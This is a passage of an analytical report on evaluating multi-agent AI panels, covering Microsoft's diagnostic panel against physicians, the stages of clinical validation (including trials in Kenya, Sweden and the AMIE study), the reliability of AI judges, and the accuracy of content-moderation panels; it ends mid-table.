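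These doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as they would in practice. The researchers imposed the ban because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. In the 2026 version, doctors scored 22.3 per cent without references and 36.1 per cent with them, so the ban had made doctors look considerably worse than they are. The score with references may overstate their ability, because some of the gain could come from finding the published case.

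The 2026 study also included 325 patients who had come in through emergency departments. According to Antipov, the panel diagnosed 80.3 per cent of them correctly and the doctors 46.8 per cent. The panel's lead was 33.5 points, down from 47 points over doctors with references on the journal cases. About four-fifths of that drop came from the doctors, who did better on patients more like the ones they normally see, and the rest from a slightly lower score for the panel.

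The AI tool's lead over physicians is still large. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the tool as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", which is correct for the journal cases. On the emergency cases, it was about 1.7 times as accurate.

### The panel against its own model

| Cases and base model | Model alone | Panel |
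|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases, o3 (2025) | 78.6%, $7,850 | 81.9%, $4,735 |
| 304 journal cases, GPT-5 | 78.9%, $8,409 | 83.2%, $5,430 |
| Journal cases, GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% |
| Journal cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| 325 emergency cases, GPT-5 | almost the same as the panel | 80.3% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and the comparison on emergency cases, come from Begeek's *DxO* (2026). All the panel scores are for the version without a spending limit.

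The panel raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, or 13 of 304 cases. GPT-5 alone was 42.8 points ahead of doctors who could use references, so the panel accounts for about a tenth of the final lead. In 2025 the gain with o3 was smaller, about ten cases, and was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. That test repeatedly shuffles the panel and single-model results and counts how often chance produces as large a gap. Most of the other models in the 2025 study did improve significantly, and weaker ones gained most.

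GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but, oddly, scored well below it alone, at about 72 per cent, and then almost 87 per cent in the panel. It is unlikely that the newer model has so much less medical knowledge. More probably, it handled the test badly when given only a simple prompt, perhaps by settling on a diagnosis too soon, and the panel's instructions corrected this. Nori and colleagues similarly suggest that models with a minimal prompt may fall back on habits from their general training, and that the panel's structure may override those habits.

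Some of the panel's apparent benefit may come from better instructions. The 2025 prompt for a model working alone contained little more than the format for questions and tests and a reminder to order enough of them to reach a diagnosis. It gave no advice about keeping several hypotheses open or looking for contrary evidence. A fairer comparison would use one agent with a single prompt containing the advice given to all five doctors.

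The same objection applies to the savings, which are otherwise the panel's strongest result on the journal cases. The lone model's prompt didn't mention money, while one panel member's only job was to save it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 panel a budget and let it cancel tests after seeing the price, it scored 80.9 per cent at 2,241 dollars per case. On a tighter budget it scored 79.6 per cent at 1,303 dollars, making it slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone and less than a sixth as expensive. Without a budget it spent more than the doctors with references, who averaged 4,725 dollars.

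The most accurate version in 2025 was an ensemble, in which several panels worked on a case separately and another panel chose among their answers. With o3, the ensemble reached 85.5 per cent, 3.6 points more than a single panel. That gain was about as large as the single panel's gain over plain o3. Having a panel choose among several independent answers from plain o3 might have helped just as much, given how well simple voting does against debate elsewhere. The 2025 results do not include that comparison.

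On the emergency cases, adding the panel to GPT-5 barely changed accuracy or cost, and with GPT-5.5 the panel's advantage disappeared too. One plausible explanation is that the journal cases often mislead a diagnostician who trusts a first impression, so a challenger is useful, while in an emergency department the first impression is more often right. Whatever the reason, a hospital should give more weight to this result than to the 83.2 per cent, because its own patients will look more like the emergency cases.

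### How far the scores can be trusted

Every patient in the journal set was ill, usually with an unusual condition. Such a test doesn't penalize a system that always suspects a rare disease, though in a clinic that system would frighten healthy people and send them for needless biopsies. Nori and colleagues state that they "could not measure false positive rates" and do not know whether the gains carry over to everyday conditions.

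The doctors were also the wrong comparison for cases this hard. A general practitioner who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist rather than trying to finish the diagnosis alone in twelve minutes. The researchers recognise this and ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. A team seems the right comparison for a system meant to imitate one. Neither version of the study compared the panel with specialists or with doctors who could confer, so the study doesn't show that the panel outperforms a hospital.

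In the 2025 study, the doctors attempted only the newest 56 of the 304 cases, while the headline AI scores covered all 304. This difference did not exaggerate the AI systems' lead, since they tended to do better on the 56. A system that scores 80 per cent on 56 cases could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 70 and 90 per cent. The gap between the panel and the doctors is far too large for this uncertainty to explain, but 56 cases are far too few to settle whether the panel beats its underlying model by three or four points.

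Nori and colleagues kept those 56 cases hidden while they developed the panel, partly to check that models were not just remembering published answers. Most of the cases were published after the models of 2025 had finished training. Newer models could have seen them in training, however. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, all 304 cases were at least several months old. Its poor score alone suggests that it did not rely much on memory, but future results on this set will be harder to interpret.

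The invented findings are a subtler problem. A model that knows the diagnosis writes them, and it is supposed to make them consistent with the case, whereas real tests produce false alarms and laboratories lose samples. If the gatekeeper's invented results are tidier than real ones, every diagnostician in the test gets an easier case than a real patient would present, and those who order many tests probably benefit most. The physicians reviewed 508 replies for leaks and other improper answers, not for whether the results were as noisy as a hospital's.

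How a simulator replies can also change how long a model keeps asking. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, studied this in another benchmark, which has 957 case reports and a simulator that sometimes replies that no relevant test information is available. They examined whether conversations that began with this reply were more likely to reach the limit of five responses. They note that a model may stop asking because of the model itself, the information it received or the rules of the test, and that overall scores make these causes hard to separate. Microsoft's use of invented results avoids such replies but adds fictional information to the record.

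The test used only text. Nobody examined a patient, read a scan or dealt with a patient's confused account of their symptoms, and the study did not follow anyone through treatment. The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own its shares, and as of late October 2026 no independent group had repeated the results, Antipov notes. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues wrote that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of the panel as an aid to doctors making real decisions. Microsoft plans to run the system alongside normal care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which would be its first test with live patients.

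### Other panels, and a model without one

Scores from other medical panels are hard to compare with these because the tasks differ so much. MDAgents (2024) first rates each question's complexity, then gives easy questions to a single agent and harder ones to a team. It scored highest on seven of ten medical benchmarks, improving on earlier methods by up to 4.2 per cent. But much of that testing used exam-style questions, which already include the relevant facts. Lu and colleagues' specialists choose from a list of candidate diagnoses, and You and colleagues' panel reads the full case report at the start.

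Microsoft's test is harder in the way that matters most here, because the panel has to find the facts before debating them. A panel that does well on the other tests may be good at weighing evidence but poor at collecting it. DxO may also have succeeded in large part because it asked good questions, which doesn't require a debate.

The Harvard and Beth Israel study is relevant to whether a panel is needed, because it tested a single model working alone. Brodeur and colleagues published it in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, consistently outperformed physicians on a range of difficult reasoning tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The summary recommends using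 such models for second opinions, especially early in a patient's care when information is limited, and only as an aid to doctors until prospective studies are done.

The scores in the two *Science* papers can't be compared directly. As Nori and colleagues describe, an early version of the Harvard study used some journal cases of the same kind, but gave the model the presenting information all at once and asked for a list of possible diagnoses and the best next test, so the model didn't have to conduct an investigation. In Microsoft's test, GPT-5 had to investigate the cases alone and still beat the doctors by a wide margin. Together, the studies leave little doubt that a strong model can outperform generalists at diagnosing written cases without a panel.

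A panel is more worth using with a weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more than 22 points from DxO, and a hospital that can only run a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep records private, might see a similar gain. But a hospital that has the choice would do better with a stronger model. GPT-5 with a simple prompt beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with the full panel by about ten points.

M3 Global Research reports that a *JAMA Network Open* study by Rao and colleagues (2026) found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are still possible, which is the weakness Dr. Challenger is meant to correct. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models are not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. The tendency to settle early fits what Microsoft's researchers saw when they read through o3's mistakes. A cheap experiment could show whether correcting it takes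 five roles or one agent with a better prompt.

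## What clinical validation would justify use on patients?

Microsoft's panel hasn't been clinically validated yet, because its published scores all come from written cases. Researchers usually validate a system in stages, by testing it on old records, running it silently beside normal care, letting patients use it under supervision, comparing it with normal care in a randomised trial, and monitoring it after release.

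Evidence from any stage supports only the claim that the researchers tested. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible marks, and the software agreed closely with eye specialists on old photographs, so there is good reason to believe that it detects the disease in photographs. The claim that it should decide who gets a referral at a particular clinic also depends on that clinic's patients and the quality of its photographs. Claims about panels are much vaguer. Saying that a panel "diagnoses well" could mean that it can solve a puzzle from a medical journal, or that patients do better when their doctors consult it.

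### Why the mix of patients matters

The same system can be useful in one clinic and a nuisance in another. In the invented example below, a panel looks for a single disease. It raises an alarm for 83 per cent of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 95 per cent of those who don't (its specificity).

| Invented example: 10,000 patients | General clinic, 1% have the disease | Specialist ward, 30% have the disease |
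|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 3,000 |
| Cases found | 83 | 2,490 |
| Cases missed | 17 | 510 |
| False alarms | 495 | 350 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 14% | 88% |

At the general clinic, 9,900 people don't have the disease, and 5 per cent of them get an alarm anyway. That makes 495 false alarms and only 83 true ones, so if every alarm led to a biopsy, the clinic would do about six needless biopsies for each useful one. The panel's specificity would have to reach about 99.2 per cent for even half of the alarms there to be true.

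Microsoft's similar score of about 83 per cent is the share of cases solved, not a sensitivity. Specificity can't be calculated from the journal set because it includes no healthy patients.

### Old records

Tests on old records are cheap and put no patient at risk, so they are a good way to reject a bad system early. The most realistic so far is the chest-pain test in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues), released in November 2026. It uses 9,302 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, which were not picked for being instructive. The model starts with what the staff knew when the patient arrived. It then orders examinations, heart tracings, blood tests and scans one at a time, each at a stated price, and receives the patient's actual result. If the hospital never did the test, the model is told that no result is available, whereas Microsoft's gatekeeper would have invented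 one.

Ten models worked through 400 of the visits individually, not as a panel. The most accurate model was right about half the time. In 139 of the visits, the patient had a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta, and the models missed between 24 and 45 per cent of these. The most accurate model missed 30 per cent, while a slightly less accurate one missed 24.5 per cent, so a hospital choosing between the two by average score would have picked the one that missed more of these conditions.

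Wu and colleagues also tested each model with the whole record at once, and with only the arrival information. When they had to choose their own tests, most models achieved between two fifths and four fifths of the improvement that the full record made possible over the arrival information alone. In the heart attacks they missed, models typically looked at only one of the record's three measurements of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A challenger agent might catch that mistake, and running a panel through this test would be a good way to find out.

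The results are weak evidence about the strongest AI systems, since all ten models were open ones that the researchers could run on their own computers. They are even weaker evidence about doctors, because although four Chinese emergency physicians scored lower than most of the models, the physicians were reading translated records from a foreign hospital.

Old records also have faults that care can't remove. They contain only what the original team did, so when a model requests a sensible blood test that the team didn't run, there is no result to give it, and that absence is a clue to what the doctors were thinking. Doctors write up a patient's history after they know the diagnosis and often mention it, so Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each history as it would have stood on arrival. The recorded diagnosis may itself be wrong. Every patient in this collection was admitted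 to hospital, so it leaves out the people whom emergency departments send home, who would probably account for many of the false alarms.

The Harvard and Beth Israel study of OpenAI's o1 used old emergency records too, and graded the model at several moments between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). A score for accuracy alone can miss harm to patients. Peter Brodeur, one of the study's researchers, points out in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that harm the patient.

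TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist published in 2025 for studies at this stage, lists what researchers should report when they evaluate a language model in medicine, including the model's version, the prompts and how people assessed the answers. A checklist like this makes weaknesses easier to see, but a poorly designed study can still satisfy every item.

### Silent running

In silent running, a system analyzes current patients' cases, but only researchers see its answers. It receives half-finished notes, late laboratory results and the hospital's real mix of serious and trivial complaints, so researchers can count false alarms under realistic conditions. The model can't have seen the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet. But silent running can't show whether doctors would follow the advice, or whether patients would be better off if they did.

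Silent running suits a panel like Microsoft's badly, because the panel can't ask its own questions and can only read what the doctors chose to collect. Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel avoids part of this problem. Patients will interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its performance with doctors' independent assessments, 字母榜 reports. If the staff don't see the system's assessments, the study will be a silent run in which the system interviews patients itself.

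The study will test triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to Reuters. Triage means deciding who needs care first, which is a different task from diagnosis. A nurse can see that a grey, sweating man needs a doctor at once without knowing what is wrong with him. A good result would therefore support using the panel to decide who is seen first, but would add little evidence about whether its diagnoses are accurate.

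### Supervised use with patients

Google has already taken its own system to this stage at the same hospital. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. It keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diseases and a note of what it still needs to ask, but it doesn't have agents debate each other. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it on people with urgent-care appointments at a primary care clinic between April and November 2025.

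Each patient chatted with AMIE by text from home up to five days before the appointment. A physician watched the whole chat over a video link and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm or patient distress. Afterwards, the physician corrected any errors with the patient, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript. Eight weeks later, a panel of three doctors read the medical records to determine the final diagnosis.

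One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they commented three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one for 90 per cent of the patients, and its first choice was correct for 56 per cent. Doctors who rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing which were AMIE's found them about as good as the clinic's overall, but thought the clinic's plans were more practical and better value.

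A run of 100 chats without a stop offers only limited reassurance. If 3 in every 100 such chats needed stopping, a run of 100 with none would still happen about one time in twenty. The patients were also at low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone who had only a phone to type on.

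The accuracy figures may also be inflated, because the clinic's doctors could see AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. In surveys covering 60 of the visits, they had read the material about three quarters of the time. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so some of AMIE's answers may have counted as correct because a doctor had read them and agreed. This could partly explain why accuracy tended to be higher among those 52.

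Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that Google's study of AMIE had no comparison group and so "does not support quantitative claims on the efficacy" of the system. They promise larger controlled studies. The study does show that patients will use such a system, that doctors find the summaries helpful, and that close supervision is possible for 100 people. That supervision took a physician's full attention for every chat, which no clinic could sustain routinely.

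Brodeur and colleagues reported their work under TRIPOD-LLM, but DECIDE-AI, a checklist from 2022, deals more directly with this stage. It covers small, early studies of AI in live care. Researchers who follow it report how people actually used the system, what went wrong, and whether anyone changed the system during the study.

### Randomised trials

Only a randomised trial can show reliably what a system changes, because chance decides who gets it, which makes the two groups otherwise alike. An experiment with the public shows why a model's good score isn't enough. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in Britain written accounts of an illness and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control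 group used whatever they normally would.

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, which was worse than the control group. The gap arose in the conversations, where people left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Even a panel that debated flawlessly could fail in the same way, because it too depends on what the patient types and how the reader understands the answer.

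Medical training seems to make a large difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those who could use a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those who could not. The students knew which findings mattered and how to interpret the model's replies. Neither experiment involved a real patient, but together they suggest that a panel tested with doctors needs testing again before anyone offers it to the public.

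The best evidence from ordinary care comes from a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care at these clinics. The researchers randomly gave half of the 103 officers in the trial a language model that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from the model to later patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months.

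The officers with the model wrote better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Their patients didn't clearly do better, which a review of the notes alone would not have shown. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients and 2.0 per cent of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the model lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the plausible range ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase.

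The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 21,600 patients to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, and more if it randomised clinicians. Deaths and hospital stays are even rarer than failures, and the researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in them would take over 100,000 patients.

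Breast screening provides an example of strong evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the other half, AI software first scored the scans for risk, so that most needed only one radiologist. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other group, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading work with AI.

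A higher detection rate can mislead, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused trouble. The trial also counted cancers found between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones. These were 12 per cent less common with AI. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse, and it did. The researchers compared radiologists using the software with normal care, then followed the women to see which of them became ill. Nobody has done this for a diagnostic panel, and it would be harder, because screening software only has to look for one disease in one kind of image.

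A trial of a panel should compare three groups of doctors, with one working as usual, one using the panel, and one using only the panel's base model. Without the third group, a hospital might pay for a debate when a single model would have helped just as much. Microsoft's own emergency cases suggest this could happen. CONSORT-AI, the 2020 checklist for reporting trials of AI, would require the researchers to report which version of the system they tested, how people worked with it, and how they analysed its errors.

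### After release

A trial of ordinary size will not detect a harm that affects one patient in 50,000, so some of the evidence can only come from routine use. Collecting complaints and known errors will not catch every harm, because a missed diagnosis often produces no complaint. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged.

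One proposal is to borrow a method from surgery to decide when a run of errors is more than bad luck. A running total goes up with each error and down a little with each correct case, and the hospital investigates if the total passes a limit set in advance. The method can detect a change but can't identify its cause. If missed diagnoses increase in January, the panel may have got worse, or patients may have been sicker because it was winter.

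### Validating a panel rather than a model

A hospital has to decide exactly what to validate when it tests a panel. Testing a single agent, such as the radiologist role, can help locate a fault, but good agents can still make a bad panel if the orchestrator picks the wrong specialists or a correct agent changes its answer during the discussion. Testing the whole panel catches these failures but leaves out the person who reads the result. The Swedish trial validated software with radiologists, and the AMIE study tested a chatbot with a physician watching, so a clinic that removed the physician to save money would be using an untested system.

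The final answer isn't enough to judge a panel by, either. As Abou Mrad and colleagues note, a system can reach a correct answer by an unsafe route, so the grader may need a record of its steps. For example, a panel that orders a risky biopsy when a blood test would have settled the diagnosis has not done well, even if it names the right disease.

#### When the base model changes

In the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients because the system had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality and may well have been right, but each model was tested in only about 50 of the 100 chats. Finding no stops in 50 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of nearly 6 per cent.

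Outside a study, such changes can happen without the hospital choosing them, because a supplier can update a model without renaming the product. An update can cause trouble even if the model is no worse overall. If the old and new versions are both right about 80 patients in 100, they may be right about different patients, and doctors who have learned when to distrust the old version will then distrust the new one in the wrong cases. Building a panel from several companies' models makes the models' errors less alike, but it also means that several companies can change the panel.

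Repeating a full trial after every update would be impossible. A sensible alternative is to fix a pass mark, then have clinicians grade the old and new versions' answers on cases the developers have never seen, without knowing which version wrote each answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest a similar approach to changes that developers choose based on an AI grader's scores. They would accept this comparison and a closely monitored release for a small, low-risk change, but want a new study with patients for one that is broad, risky and hard to undo. For a panel, a new base model should usually count as a large change because it replaces every agent at once. A regulator may have its own rules about updates, but even where the law requires no check, a hospital needs to know whether its evidence still applies.

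#### Different answers for the same patient

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a panel can give different answers to the same case. A panel that is right 80 per cent of the time might always be right about 80 patients in 100 and always wrong about the other 20, or it might have an 80 per cent chance of being right about each patient. These possibilities call for different precautions. Running each case twice would only repeat the first panel's mistakes, but the second panel's answers would differ for at least 32 patients in 100, and a doctor could look more closely at those.

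Researchers should run each case several times and report how often the diagnosis changes. They should also state in advance which run counts, because choosing afterwards would let them raise the panel's score by picking its best results.

#### Results for different patients

A system can perform well on average and still serve one group badly. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes how researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested AI triage for this problem. They used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail and asked again, 221,556 times in all. A single stigmatising detail in the record moved some of the patients who later got worse down the queue.

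Agents that share a base model would probably share such a prejudice, and their agreement would make it look like a medical judgement. The remedy is to report errors separately for each group, which requires far more patients than most early studies have. Only five patients in the AMIE study, about 5 per cent, were Asian. The study's patients also tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients, and supervisors noticed that older people, who typed more slowly and took more medicines, needed much more time.

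#### AI as the examiner

Written diagnoses take a long time to grade, so researchers increasingly use a judge agent. Microsoft and Wu et al. both did this. Wu et al. first found that their judge's marks were on average 0.32 points lower than a physician's, on a scale of 1 to 5. After they rewrote the marking rules, the gap was 0.03. That is an improvement, but they fitted the rules to one physician, and an average gap near zero can also mean that generous and harsh mistakes cancel out.

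A judge's agreement with clinicians can also be a poor guide to whether it catches unsafe output. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example in which clinicians and a judge each grade 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. The judge passes all five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones, so it agrees with the clinicians on 90 of the 100 notes without catching any of the unsafe ones. Real judges can come close to this. The paper cites an evaluation of an AI system that advises on the care of children, in which judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed between 89 and 100 per cent of those that physicians considered unsafe.

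Judges are especially bad at noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues found that eight judge designs did little better than guessing at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. This is a serious weakness when judging diagnoses, because the dangerous error is often a disease nobody mentioned. Small changes in wording also affect judges' decisions. In an audit of three commercial note-taking systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent.

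In the evaluation of the children's system, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the physicians. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that when the judge and the system come from the same family of models, both can lack the same knowledge. The judge then passes the system's errors, and their agreement looks like accuracy. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 13 involved no human expert, 36 did not test the judge for bias, and none checked whether its scores stayed the same over time.

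Judge agents are still useful for sorting thousands of answers while a panel is in development. Before the panel is used on patients, clinicians should grade a random sample of the answers, including ones the judge passed, and report how many dangerous errors the judge missed.

### Do long trials cost lives?

Some people will object that this validation takes too long. If a panel does catch diseases that doctors miss, patients suffer while researchers collect outcome data. Microsoft's panel also went from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 within about a year, so a trial that followed patients for two years would report on a system that nobody still used.

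The second half of the objection is hard to dismiss, but much of what researchers learn from a trial isn't about the model. The Kenyan trial showed that better notes don't necessarily make patients healthier, and Bean and colleagues showed that people can fail to get good advice from a model that is able to give it. A newer model might narrow either gap, but nobody should assume it will. Researchers can also test a service with planned updates instead of one frozen version, if each update passes a comparison with the previous version and they record which version each patient had.

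The argument about lost lives depends on a benefit that the trial is supposed to establish. The Kenyan system looked ready, but its measured effect on patients could have been zero. A panel that raises false alarms at the rate in the invented example would also harm patients by causing biopsies and worry, and by taking up appointments that sicker people needed.

Trials don't have to be slow, either. The Kenyan trial enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in twelve weeks, followed each for 14 days, and spent about four cents per patient on the model. A hospital group that has already decided to introduce a panel can do so at a few clinics at a time, in random order. The clinics still waiting serve as the comparison, and every clinic eventually gets the panel.

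The amount of evidence required should also depend on how the panel is used. Silent running and a supervised study might be enough for a panel that gives a second opinion to a specialist who has already examined the patient, if monitoring continues. A panel that decides who goes home from an emergency department should need a randomised trial first, because patients it wrongly discharges will leave before anyone can catch the mistake.

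The objection is strongest where patients have no doctor to turn to. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in wealthy countries. An AI panel that is worse than a good doctor could still be better than the care people there get now. But a model trained mostly on records from rich countries is also most likely to misjudge which diseases are common and which tests a clinic can do in these places. They therefore have the strongest reason both to start using panels early and to do so first in a trial.

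## How well do AI panels judge online content?

Moderation panels are at an earlier stage of testing than medical ones. Researchers have mostly tested them on text and images that people had already labelled, much as they first test diagnostic panels on old records. Recent studies report that panels score at least seven points higher than a single agent. Much of that lead seems to come from extra information or a second reading of the post, and it is less clear how much debate itself contributes.

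### Where a panel would sit

Moderation on a large platform has roughly four steps. Software detects posts that may break the rules, a model or a person decides what to do with each one, the platform notifies the user, and the user can appeal. Small classifiers handle detection, so a panel could decide the cases they classify with low confidence, or review appeals.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aetheria* that their panel took 6.88 seconds per item, not counting the time needed to describe any picture in words. For each item, it called a language model six times and used 11,710 tokens. A platform that sent it a million posts a day would need about 80 copies running around the clock and nearly 12 billion tokens a day.

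The researchers propose the panel for high-stakes reviews and appeals, and say it is orders of magnitude faster than manual review, which can take minutes. But ordinary moderators spend only about 10 to 30 seconds on a post, according to *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024). The panel is therefore perhaps one and a half to four times as fast as a person for routine decisions.

### Five designs and their scores

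*PREDICT* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use debate to identify hate speech. Public hate speech datasets use different labelling criteria, so what a model learns from one may not carry over to another. To address this, *PREDICT* used agents that debated from contrasting viewpoints. Later designs gave agents other jobs, such as fetching past cases or speaking for a particular group.

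In *MV-Debate*, a judge agent scores the four analysts' answers in each round, and the analysts read the highest-scoring one before trying again. The researchers used 500 items each from collections of sarcasm, hateful memes and false news. A panel of different commercial models averaged 84.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.1 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best single model.

The panel did best on sarcasm, where it led by 9.8 points, but sarcasm alone rarely breaks a platform's rules. On hateful memes, it led the best single model by 3.4 points, or 17 memes. However, GPT-4o alone had a higher F1 on the memes, a score that is high only if a system finds most of the harmful items and seldom flags harmless ones. It scored 71.5, and the panel scored 70.9. GPT-4o alone also led on false news, by 75.8 to 70.1.

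The exchange between agents did seem to help on sarcasm. With all four analysts running on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, accuracy rose from 76.6 per cent after one round to 82.1 after four. When the analysts read all the earlier answers instead of only the best, accuracy fell to 70.1, below the 75.4 that Llama scored alone. But the judge that picked the best answer was Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 82.5 alone, so the panel's improvement may largely reflect Claude's opinion, passed on through the answers it picked.

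Aetheria has a strict debater that looks for danger and a loose debater that looks for an innocent reading. Before they start, another agent fetches similar past cases whose correct answers are known. An arbiter rules after two rounds, and clears the item if neither side has made a convincing case. He et al. tested Aetheria on 3,274 items. These were requests to AI systems, such as a question about the history of a bomb in a picture, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well it judges posts people write for each other.

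On items that combined text and a picture, Aetheria's F1 was 84, and the best rival, a small safety classifier, scored 75. The researchers then tested the panel with parts removed. It scored 80 without the past cases and 70 without the debaters. But debate between the two debaters seemed to add little, since removing either one left the score at 83, and in a separate run two rounds of debate did no better than one.

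Nearly all the gain on these items therefore came from giving the arbiter one written analysis to read before it ruled. A single agent that wrote out its own analysis first might do as well, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Having both debaters did help with pictures without text, where the panel scored 87 with both and 82 or 77 with only one.

*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) replaces debate with consultation. A moderator agent reads a text and, if unsure, consults an agent that represents the group the text is about. The system builds this second agent from Wikipedia pages. If someone writes that America should return to "how things were in the South before", the pages would supply the history of slavery and segregation.

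The system was tested on 600 short texts about six groups, from a machine-written collection in which hateful texts rarely contain open abuse. It caught 75 per cent of the hateful texts, compared with 59 per cent for the same model reasoning step by step, and flagged no more of the harmless ones. Averaging the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts left alone gives a balanced accuracy of 86.0 per cent for the system and 77.4 per cent for step-by-step reasoning.

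It is unclear how much of this was due to the consultation. Without it, the moderator caught 35 per cent of the hateful texts, and none of those about LGBTQ people. The same model with a bare prompt caught 42 per cent overall and 43 per cent of those about LGBTQ people. The moderator's instructions had apparently made the model worse, perhaps because they allowed it to answer "unsure", so the consultation first had to make up for that loss. A fairer comparison would be with one agent that reasons step by step with the same Wikipedia pages in its prompt.

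*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a system that predicts whether one particular user would find a comment hateful. PRISM learns from the comments the user flags how sensitive that user is on ten dimensions, such as insult and violence. A manager agent then sends each new comment to up to three expert agents (a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist). If they disagree, the manager can call a "ghost" agent that imitates the user.

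The researchers tested PRISM on 1,702 judgements by 100 people, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable comments. Applying one rule to everybody scored 61.8. A single agent given the user's profile scored 74.5, and the panel scored 81.5. Knowing the user therefore added 12.7 points, and dividing the work among experts added another 7.0. The experts don't debate, so the 7-point gain is little evidence of whether debate helps.

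PRISM errs heavily toward hiding comments. It missed only two of the 752 comments that users had found hateful, but hid 311 of the 950 they had found acceptable, about a third. The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers probably used some of the same ratings to build the profiles and to test PRISM. Each person had rated only 10 to 25 comments, and the test's 1,702 judgements average 17 per person. In another experiment, the researchers held some ratings back for testing, and personal profiles built from just two ratings still beat the universal rule.

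| Study and measure | One agent | Panel | What the panel had besides extra agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MV-Debate*, accuracy | 77.1 | 84.9 | Several different base models |
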